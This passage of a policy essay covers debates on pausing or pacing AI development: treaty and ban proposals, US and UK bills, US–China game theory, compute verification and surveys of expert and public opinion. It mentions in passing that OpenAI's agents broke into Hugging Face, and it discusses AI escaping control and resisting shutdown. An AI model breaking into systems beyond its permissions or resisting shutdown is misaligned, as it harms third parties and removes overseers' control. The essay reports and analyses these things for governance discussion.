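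Verification depends mainly on chips, because they are much easier to find than algorithms. Countries would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors would monitor their use. A hidden group of 16 could not break the treaty quickly, because it would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations at the same 40% efficiency. The draft also includes methods for locating chips that companies have already bought, and it would introduce the controls in stages.

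This is the most complete proposal, since it covers chips, training and research together. It is also the most intrusive, which strengthens the accelerationists' fear of concentrated power. The ban on research is especially worrying, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell whether a mathematician is working on forbidden ideas. MIRI responds that without such a ban, better algorithms would soon make the limits on chips ineffective. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility may accept these drawbacks, but they are still substantial.

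Supporters of a treaty point to earlier agreements on dangerous technology. Hunt mentions that 98% of nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The comparison shows that rivals can agree to give up a weapon, but AI, unlike chemical weapons, might also cure diseases and make its owners rich.

### A ban on superintelligence

The October 2025 statement that Geoffrey Hinton signed makes lifting the prohibition depend on scientific consensus and public support, but it doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. This vagueness probably helped attract signatories as different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, but a law has to be more specific.

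ControlAI has drafted a ban on superintelligence for the United States. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Miotti, says the draft would let other AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. He wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and use its control over the chip supply to keep others from building it. He doesn't want a global regulator.

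ControlAI also drafted the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament on September 8. The bill would ban any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The ban would cover such a system whether or not it met any definition of AGI.

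Nobody can safely test whether a system could overpower a government, and by the time the answer is obvious it may be too late. The bill deals with this by letting ministers monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. That is sensible, but it postpones the hardest decision, which is what to restrict. Restricting large training runs would make the ban a limit on computing power, while restricting AI systems that help to build their successors would make it more like a permanent version of Amodei's waiting period.

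The bill is unlikely to become law. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, bills from individual members rarely pass, and this one lacked the government's backing. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government rejected the approach. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for November 13.

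Burnham has since offered a different plan. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he calls for an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He doesn't propose a ban. In November, a parliamentary committee went further in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It recommended a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

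In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced matching bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, the bills would permanently ban superintelligence, create a federal department for AI, and impose a pause on systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a federal review process was working. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

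GPT-4 probably exceeded that threshold in 2023, and the company with 100,000 chips would reach it in three days. The pause would therefore affect far more than the few frontier models. Supporters can reply that the pause is temporary and gives Congress a reason to set up the review process quickly, but a Congress that opposed AI development could prolong the pause by never finishing the process.

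Both American bills were still in committee in late November. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, which improves the chances of a law of this kind. But unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again. Trump could veto any bill that passed, and he has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

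### Whether pacing legitimises the race

Miotti thinks merely slowing down "would do nothing" to reduce the threat of extinction. This is too strong, because a slowdown does reduce the threat if the extra time lets researchers make AI safer or gives governments a chance to agree on a ban. His argument works better against a slowdown in which people waste the extra time, or one that leads politicians to believe they have already dealt with the problem.

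Amodei defends staying in the race with what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. He admits that this works better if Anthropic is leading, and that leading also speeds up the field.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is thereby running two races, one to better practices and one to superintelligence. He argues that if the best practices are still inadequate, encouraging everyone to adopt them doesn't make up for encouraging everyone to go faster. OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, so the race to better practices is real. Whether its benefits outweigh the harm of speeding up the race to superintelligence depends on how much safety such practices provide, which neither man can measure.

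This quarrel became public when the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, released its "MisAnthropic Statement" on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories. They write that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

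The best evidence for the charge is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment, made in its 2023 safety policy, to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* also reports that the company's investor filing presented Claude's help in building the next Claude as a "virtuous cycle" and a possible competitive advantage. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, contrasts this with Anthropic's public warnings about the same process.

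The two descriptions are compatible, since something can be both profitable and dangerous. But they give investors and regulators reason to doubt that Anthropic will stop voluntarily when stopping costs the most. Anthropic could answer that it has since delayed a training run and asked for a law that would bind it. The law would matter more, because Anthropic could end a voluntary delay as easily as it withdrew its earlier promise.

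The statement is weaker evidence that its signatories agree about what to do. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, and Steven Pinker among them. Tegmark and MIRI president Nate Soares, who want to stop the race, also signed. People who oppose any central control of AI and people who want a global treaty can both distrust Anthropic.

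Some of the campaigners have also proposed concentrating power. Dossier points out that Miotti once supported an international consortium that would have run the world's only AGI project and had the exclusive right to do the most critical research. His support for it makes the complaint about Anthropic "amassing power" look more like an objection to a private company holding such power than to concentrated power in general, though it doesn't refute his case for a ban.

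The critics accept some of Amodei's proposals. Lifland supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and wants a longer waiting period. Mowshowitz agrees that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm. But the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting regulation. If the new Congress takes up Amodei's five principles, Anthropic's lobbying over the details will be better evidence of its intentions than either of his essays.

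## Whether anyone can slow down while rivals do not

A law that bound every American AI company would leave Chinese companies free to carry on. Accelerationists conclude that the United States shouldn't slow down at all, while campaigners for a treaty conclude that it needs an agreement with China. Both groups accept that a country that slows down alone may lose its lead, but they disagree about what the winner of the race would get.

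### Two games with the same moves

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or slow down, and each country gets a score for the outcome. The table lists the American score first, and all the numbers are invented. In the middle column, winning is safe. In the right-hand column, any race has a 50% chance of producing a superintelligence that nobody controls, which leaves both countries with zero.

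| Outcome | Winning is safe | A race has a 50% chance of ruining both |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the US races | 4, 1 | 2, 0.5 |
| Only China races | 1, 4 | 0.5, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The middle column shows a prisoner's dilemma. If China slows down, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed down. A promise to slow down is worth little unless someone can punish a country for breaking it.

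The right-hand column shows a coordination game. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, but if China slows down, the United States now does better by slowing down too, since it gets 3 instead of 2. Neither country gains by cheating on an agreement the other keeps. They may still race, because each fears the other will.

With these scores, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once a race has more than a 25% chance of ruining both countries. That assumes a joint slowdown removes the danger entirely. If it still left a 20% risk, the threshold would rise to 40%. People who think that AI is very dangerous but that extra time wouldn't help therefore still face a prisoner's dilemma.

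In the coordination game, the United States' best choice depends on how likely it thinks China is to slow down. At a 50% risk, it should slow down if it thinks China is at least 33% likely to do the same. At a 30% risk, the threshold rises to about 78%. Countries can also cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if the game repeats, since a country that cheats today can expect its rival to race from then on. With the scores above, that threat is enough to prevent cheating only if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. It won't deter a country that thinks the first to build superintelligence wins for good, because that country doesn't expect another round.

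### Which game people think they are in

Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins fits the prisoner's dilemma, while PauseAI's position fits the coordination game. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander quotes PauseAI's answer to questions about China, which is that China should also want a treaty if the treaty binds other nations and has enough enforcement. That is plausible only if China's leaders also think that winning the race could ruin them.

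Dario Amodei warns both that AI could escape human control and that it could let the Chinese Communist Party dominate democracies militarily. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) sees a contradiction between these warnings. He asks how a slight advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, we should assume that the United States would still control it. The two fears aren't strictly contradictory, because an AI could be controllable and still decisive in a war, but this may be true only for a narrow range of abilities. Bauschard still agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

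The same reasoning applies to companies and even individuals. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his specialist programming within a year, but he keeps working because other companies would build such models without him. He also says he chose DeepSeek because he doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, much as Amodei doesn't want the Chinese government to.

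Anthropic pledged in June to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. That criticism is fair if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a coordination game a conditional pledge is useful because rivals then know that they wouldn't be slowing down alone. OpenAI's safety framework, by contrast, has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones (Rodriguez 2026).

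### How large the American lead is

In his November essay, Amodei estimated that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor gave about the same range as an upper limit. Both estimates are informed judgments about the abilities of the best models, and they are hard to check. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in a discussion on ChinaTalk that nobody can really measure the frontier. The best American models may also be ones the public hasn't seen.

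Other estimates look much larger because they measure computing power or chipmaking rather than models. Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. Anthropic says that democracies have a "substantial lead in compute", which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China is probably "many years behind" in making chips. A country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models if it uses its chips efficiently or copies what others have learned.

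Copying seems to be part of the explanation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in July that Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If that is right, Chinese companies might slow down near the frontier once American companies stopped releasing better models to copy. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, particularly if the question is whether China would push the frontier far beyond where Americans left it. He may be right, but the companies accusing their rivals of copying stand to benefit from the accusation, and nobody has tested what would happen if the leaders stopped.

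Open weights further shorten the American lead over everyone else. Once a Chinese company publishes a strong model's weights, an American slowdown can't keep that level of ability from anyone, including criminals.

A single company's nearest rival is usually American. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Tech Trenches, he said Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". While Anthropic was postponing its next training run, Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

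### How much time a country can gain alone

A country that slows down alone can't gain more time than its lead. Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous level of ability in two years at full speed, and Chinese companies nine months later. If the Americans slow down by more than nine months, the Chinese get there first. Spreading the slowdown over several years doesn't change this.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he estimates that the lead is at most a year. He would lengthen it with export controls. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him as saying that careful regulation at home and strong controls abroad offer "the best of both worlds". He wants Congress to pass three bills on chips and chip-making equipment, and to block China's remote access to data centres. InfoCom's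 *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that a longer lead would let companies develop their models more carefully.

The controls could matter a great deal if they work. In the example, Chinese companies need 2.75 years at full speed. If controls made them a third slower, they would need about 4.1 years, and American companies could take roughly two extra years, the upper end of what Amodei asks for, and still arrive first. But nobody knows how much the controls slow China down, and the controls could encourage China to build its own chip industry. Bessent noticed that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still buy.

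Lifland thinks two years would not be enough, because he expects safety work to take many years even if AI speeds it up. He reads Amodei as implying that the United States could make the risk very small largely by itself. Amodei does not quite say this, and the third step of his September plan is to seek an agreement with China.

Amodei and Lifland's group therefore disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. Export controls and careful use of the lead over China might be enough if it takes 18 months, but no plausible lead would be long enough if it takes ten years. They also disagree about what to do first. Amodei would restrict China's chips while seeking its cooperation. Lifland and his colleagues would pause and negotiate first, and would try to slow China down only if the talks failed. Chip controls could be a concession to offer in such talks, or they could convince Beijing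 that the talks aren't sincere.

This dispute matters little for less ambitious measures. Alexander estimates that the specific safety rules people were demanding when he wrote would affect the race with China by perhaps 1% to 2%, reducing a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would have a larger effect, but the two-month delay Lifland estimates is still shorter than a six-month lead.

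A company that pauses may lose its lead faster once AI does most of the research. Rodriguez points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but a competitor whose AI could do all the research might make several months' progress in that time. This is a reason to negotiate before research is automated, but someone who expects to automate it first could also treat it as a reason to race now and slow down later with a bigger lead.

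### How governments have responded

The Trump administration mostly sees AI as a competition. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called it "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI in general.) Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. On November 16, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

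Beijing saw Amodei's September proposal to slow AI as an attempt to contain China. In the essay proposing it, Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The state newspaper China Daily wrote that one aim was "to blunt China's AI advance", and compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI.

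The containment reading is partly correct, since Amodei openly wants democracies to keep the largest lead they can. But the Chinese government may also be worried about AI. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* notes that Xi Jinping said in July that AI should always remain under human control. Chinese regulators have warned that AI could develop beyond human control, and China Daily itself called for the two countries to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

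The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. When Trump and Xi met in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called talks with the United States an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

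Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no written statement from the talks that included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency, which reported that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI "under human control".

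Nothing announced so far limits how fast the United States or China develops AI. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Still, a hotline and shared tests could help if the two countries are in a coordination game, where each one's willingness to slow down depends on what it believes about the other.

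### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Suppose both countries did agree to pause training. Factories would keep making chips unless the agreement covered those too, and when the pause ended, companies could train much larger models than before. If research stops but chips keep accumulating, a pause of T years delays progress by only

$$D=T\times\frac{a}{a+h}$$

Here h is how many times a year the stock of chips doubles, and a is how many times a year better algorithms double what each chip can achieve. If h and a are both 1, companies have four times as many chips after a two-year pause. That is the same gain as a year of ordinary progress, so the pause delays AI by one year rather than two. If researchers also keep improving algorithms on small machines during the pause, the lasting delay may be close to zero. This is why Lifland expects so little from Anthropic's six-week postponement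 of one training run.

The jump after the pause would skip the intermediate models and may matter more than the lost delay, but it wouldn't be immediate. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations that takes 289 days on 100,000 chips would still take 72 days on 400,000. Governments could also restrict the installation of new chips during the pause, or raise the permitted size of training runs in steps after it. Even without such restrictions, companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, although they would still use some to serve customers.

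Accumulating chips makes a one-sided pause less damaging to the country that pauses, since that country keeps its chips and can recover some of the lost ground. But it also makes a broken treaty more dangerous, because a country with four times as many chips can train a forbidden model in a quarter of the time, which leaves inspectors less time to notice.

### What inspectors can check

Large training runs are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 needs about 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible from above. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, so governments could count new chips near their source. Chips that companies have already bought or smuggled are harder to find. A warehouse with 1,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>25</sup>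 operations in 289 days. That is probably about half of what GPT-4 needed, and far less than the most advanced models need now, but better algorithms would make such a site more dangerous every year.

Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. One method is for the operator to keep a record of each computation and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors then choose pieces of the record at random, run them again, and see whether the results match. If a share f of the pieces is false and inspectors check n of them, they catch the operator with probability

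$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of the record is false, checking 300 pieces will find a false one about 95% of the time. That is higher than the 78% confidence required in the coordination game when the risk was 30%, but the method can't detect anything run on undeclared chips. Rerunning a computation also requires access to the model, and both countries would be reluctant to show their best models to the other's inspectors. Anthropic postponed its training run partly to protect its next model from theft.

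A promise not to use a new model for AI research is much harder to check than a limit on training. The company can still use the model for customers, and the chips do similar work in both cases. Much of modern training also looks a lot like serving customers, because it consists of a model producing answers to practice problems. To check a promise about how a model is used, someone has to see what the staff are doing. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying commitments to pacing. It's hard to imagine Chinese evaluators working inside Anthropic, or American ones inside DeepSeek, so an international deal would probably have to rely on limits that inspectors can check from chips and power use.

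### Antitrust law

American companies that want to slow down together also face a legal obstacle. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to delay better products are restricting what customers can buy. A company that loses an antitrust suit may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

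Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. An American society of engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978 because the law doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could argue that their case is different because they are preventing a catastrophe rather than protecting their fees, but they may not want to test that argument in court.

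Without an antitrust exemption, a company may still slow down by itself, as Anthropic did, and a rival may independently decide to follow. Companies may also lobby together for a law. But if two companies promise each other to delay their next models, the exchange starts to look like an agreement, even though companies in a coordination game need such promises.

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, with officials in the room to stop companies from discussing prices or customers. A group of large companies would still decide how fast everyone's products improve, which critics such as Aidan Gomez call a cartel. A mandatory waiting period would largely avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

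## How views on arrival and views on speed combine

Whether Congress passes a waiting period will depend partly on how many people want one and on whether people who disagree about AGI's arrival can still agree about slowing down. The table sorts well-known participants by their views on both questions. It includes only people whose dated statements support both placements, and "empty" means that nobody discussed so far qualifies.

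| View on AGI | Faster | As now, with regulation | Pacing | Pause or ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | Jensen Huang | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Within a few years | Empty | Empty | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | Daniel Kokotajlo |
| Far off | Empty | Yann LeCun | Empty | Gary Marcus (for OpenAI only) |
| Not a meaningful question | Empty | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | Empty | Empty |

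Altman's placement is the firmest, because within about three weeks he said both that OpenAI would probably have AGI by the end of 2026 and that the frontier needed pacing. Hassabis expects AGI by 2028 or 2029 and wrote in September that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward", as The Indian Express reports. Amodei's own date is older, from March 2025, when Barfield, writing for the news agency AFP, quoted him as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". Kokotajlo forecast an intelligence explosion in 2027 and leads the AI Futures Project, whose policy is the pause.

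The New York Times lists Huang under "speed up", though his argument that no company should ask for more AI regulation is also compatible with keeping today's pace. LeCun says language models won't reach human-level intelligence, which is a claim about the method rather than the date. He opposes a slowdown but accepts safety standards. Marcus wrote the day after Astra's release that imminent AGI wasn't what worried him, and he wanted one company to pause. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone, and in 2026 they argued against extraordinary restrictions.

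The rule leaves out Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Jakub Pachocki, because their statements quoted earlier answer only one of the two questions clearly. Pachocki also called racing ahead at all costs "absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), but that remark is only about speed.

Secondhand accounts are a poor substitute for people's own statements. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that six prize-winning researchers and executives, including LeCun, jointly declared in late 2025 that AI had reached human level in important cognitive tasks. Reading that as a claim of AGI would put LeCun in the top row with Huang, which contradicts what LeCun himself says.

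A combination can be coherent even if its cell is empty. Someone could think AGI is decades away and still want pacing, because weaker systems can already hack. Famous people are also a small and unusual sample, and surveys suggest that some people do hold the views in some of the empty cells.

### What AI researchers say

At least one survey has asked researchers directly whether AGI already exists. Between October 1 and 9, 2026, Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the results, 22.3% said AGI exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4%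 in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible.

On speed, 39.2% wanted to slow frontier development, 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Playtech doesn't report how answers to the two questions overlapped. If the answers were unrelated, about 13 of the 103 researchers would believe both that AGI exists and that AI should slow down or pause. The actual number could be anywhere from 0 to 23. This combination of views, which hardly any prominent person has clearly endorsed, may therefore be fairly common among researchers, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm it.

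The survey also shows that researchers can think AGI needs a breakthrough without thinking it is far off. While 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental discovery, 66% thought it already existed or would within five years. These shares add up to about 118%, so at least 18% of the researchers gave both answers. Unless they answered carelessly, most of those who did presumably expect the discovery soon. LeCun might too, which is another reason to treat his place in the table as approximate.

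Cybernews surveyed only 103 people, so the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points even if the respondents had been chosen at random. Over 40% of them were in Europe and only about a fifth were in North America, where most of the leading AI companies are.

Earlier surveys were larger but asked different questions. In the March 2025 survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The Decoder reports that 67% of the participants were academics and 53% were from North America. The lower figure in the Cybernews survey, 52.4%, may reflect changed minds, but it may equally reflect the different question and sample.

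Tech Brew (2025) reports a survey of AI researchers in which 51% said AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The question gave no date. About four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should. Many researchers therefore expect AGI eventually without wanting to hurry towards it.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, has the largest sample, with 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error below two percentage points. But the survey took place when GPT-4 was the best-known frontier model, so it is now mainly useful as history.

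The blogger Tree of Woe predicted in *Well, That Happened Fast* that during 2026 people would increasingly agree that AI is powerful but split over whether that is good. The table partly fits this prediction, since Altman and Kokotajlo both expect AGI soon but disagree about how much AI development to stop. Marcus and LeCun don't fit it, because they still dispute how capable the models are.

### What the American public says

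In September 2026, the share of Americans who would halt AI development ranged from very small to more than two thirds, depending on the question. In a Data for Progress poll of over 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the Sanders–Casar proposal and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so people who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both.

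Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between September 13 and 15. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue, and 22% didn't know. The survey didn't include slowing down as an option. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, gave adults four options, including slowing down, which 47% chose. Another 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

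CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted between September 16 and 18. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down. But most also said the United States must develop AI faster than China. The country can do both only if China slows down too or the American lead is big enough, and respondents didn't have to choose.

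Public opinion probably changed less in 2026 than the arguments among company leaders. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, before the break-in at Hugging Face, 65% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. In October, after the break-in and Amodei's essay, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC put the figure at 64%, with only 8% saying "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

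The parties may have moved apart, however. In June, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, about half of Republicans and three quarters of Democrats said so. Trump publicly rejected a slowdown between the two polls, which may have influenced his supporters, but the pollsters also used different methods.

Support for caution predates the current dispute. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in an August 2023 survey of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a slowdown, found that nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI.

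Poll wording can exaggerate this agreement. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten preferred a careful approach to managing risks and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people will say they oppose being careful, and those who chose the careful approach could want anything from safety tests to a ten-year moratorium.

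### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, mostly academics. He set a high bar for AGI, defining it as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. He then asked when people should build it: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible.

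The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to want AGI sooner and to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and they expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always turn AI off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

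Views on arrival and views on speed are logically independent, but in this survey the people who took early arrival most seriously often wanted to wait. Safety researchers agreed more than academics that existing methods could produce AGI, and disagreed more that it was too far away to worry about. Most of them wanted to build it eventually, but not soon.

Field suggests that many skeptics don't know the research on AI safety. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. But knowing a term from the safety literature was often only weakly related to concern. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23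 with believing that people overstate the risk. It therefore accounted for only about 5% of the variation in this belief.

The causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Field's experiment gives his explanation little support. Participants read a short passage, usually a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and a longer course might change opinions more.

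The sample has further limits. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. People interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in which Field took part. Their average scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. The survey also predates the break-in at Hugging Face, which might have changed some people's minds about the off switch.

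### Three people who changed position

Altman has changed direction more than once. In 2023 he signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI and told the Senate he favoured regulating powerful models. The same year, Vox quoted him as saying that people in liberal democracies should "cheer on the success of OpenAI". By mid-2025, according to The New York Times, he was describing technological change as gradual and manageable. After his own company's agents broke into Hugging Face, he said it might be time to slow down and that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in the preceding weeks. The break-in plausibly explains this latest shift, because the timing fits and because it was evidence against the claim that companies could manage technological change.

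Amodei says that the models have changed and that those of 2023 were too weak for a pause to make sense. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its promise of a unilateral pause in February 2026, when its models were already far more capable than in 2023.

Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, founded an AI company months later, and endorsed Amodei's essay in 2026. The New York Times notes that he has long put the odds of AI "going bad" at roughly 10% to 20%. If that estimate stayed about the same, a change in how dangerous he thinks AI is can't explain why he joined the race and later supported slowing it. He gave no reason in his three-word endorsement.

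None of the three attributed his change to the arrival of AGI. Altman and Amodei pointed to what AI systems had done or could do, and people can check such claims without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

### What each group stands to gain

Accusations of self-interest usually go in one direction, from accelerationists to safety advocates or back. Nearly everyone in the debate has something to gain.

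| Group | Possible gain | Claim to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and technology investors | Chip sales, more valuable holdings | Slowing AI would do more harm than good |
| Leading AI companies | Higher share prices, rules that burden rivals | Their models are powerful enough to need pacing |
| Founders of rival approaches | Investment in their own method | Language models are a dead end |
| Safety researchers and campaigners | Grants, donations, influence | Catastrophe is likely without more safety work |
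| Authors and commentators | Book sales, subscribers, speaking fees | AI is mostly hype, or is about to change everything |
| Politicians | Donations and votes | Their policy will protect jobs or beat China |

These interests don't always match a person's stated position. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that want pacing, and in September it agreed to buy Hugging Face. Satya Nadella supports pacing, but he also wants customers to avoid depending on a single model provider, which could benefit Microsoft because it sells access to several.

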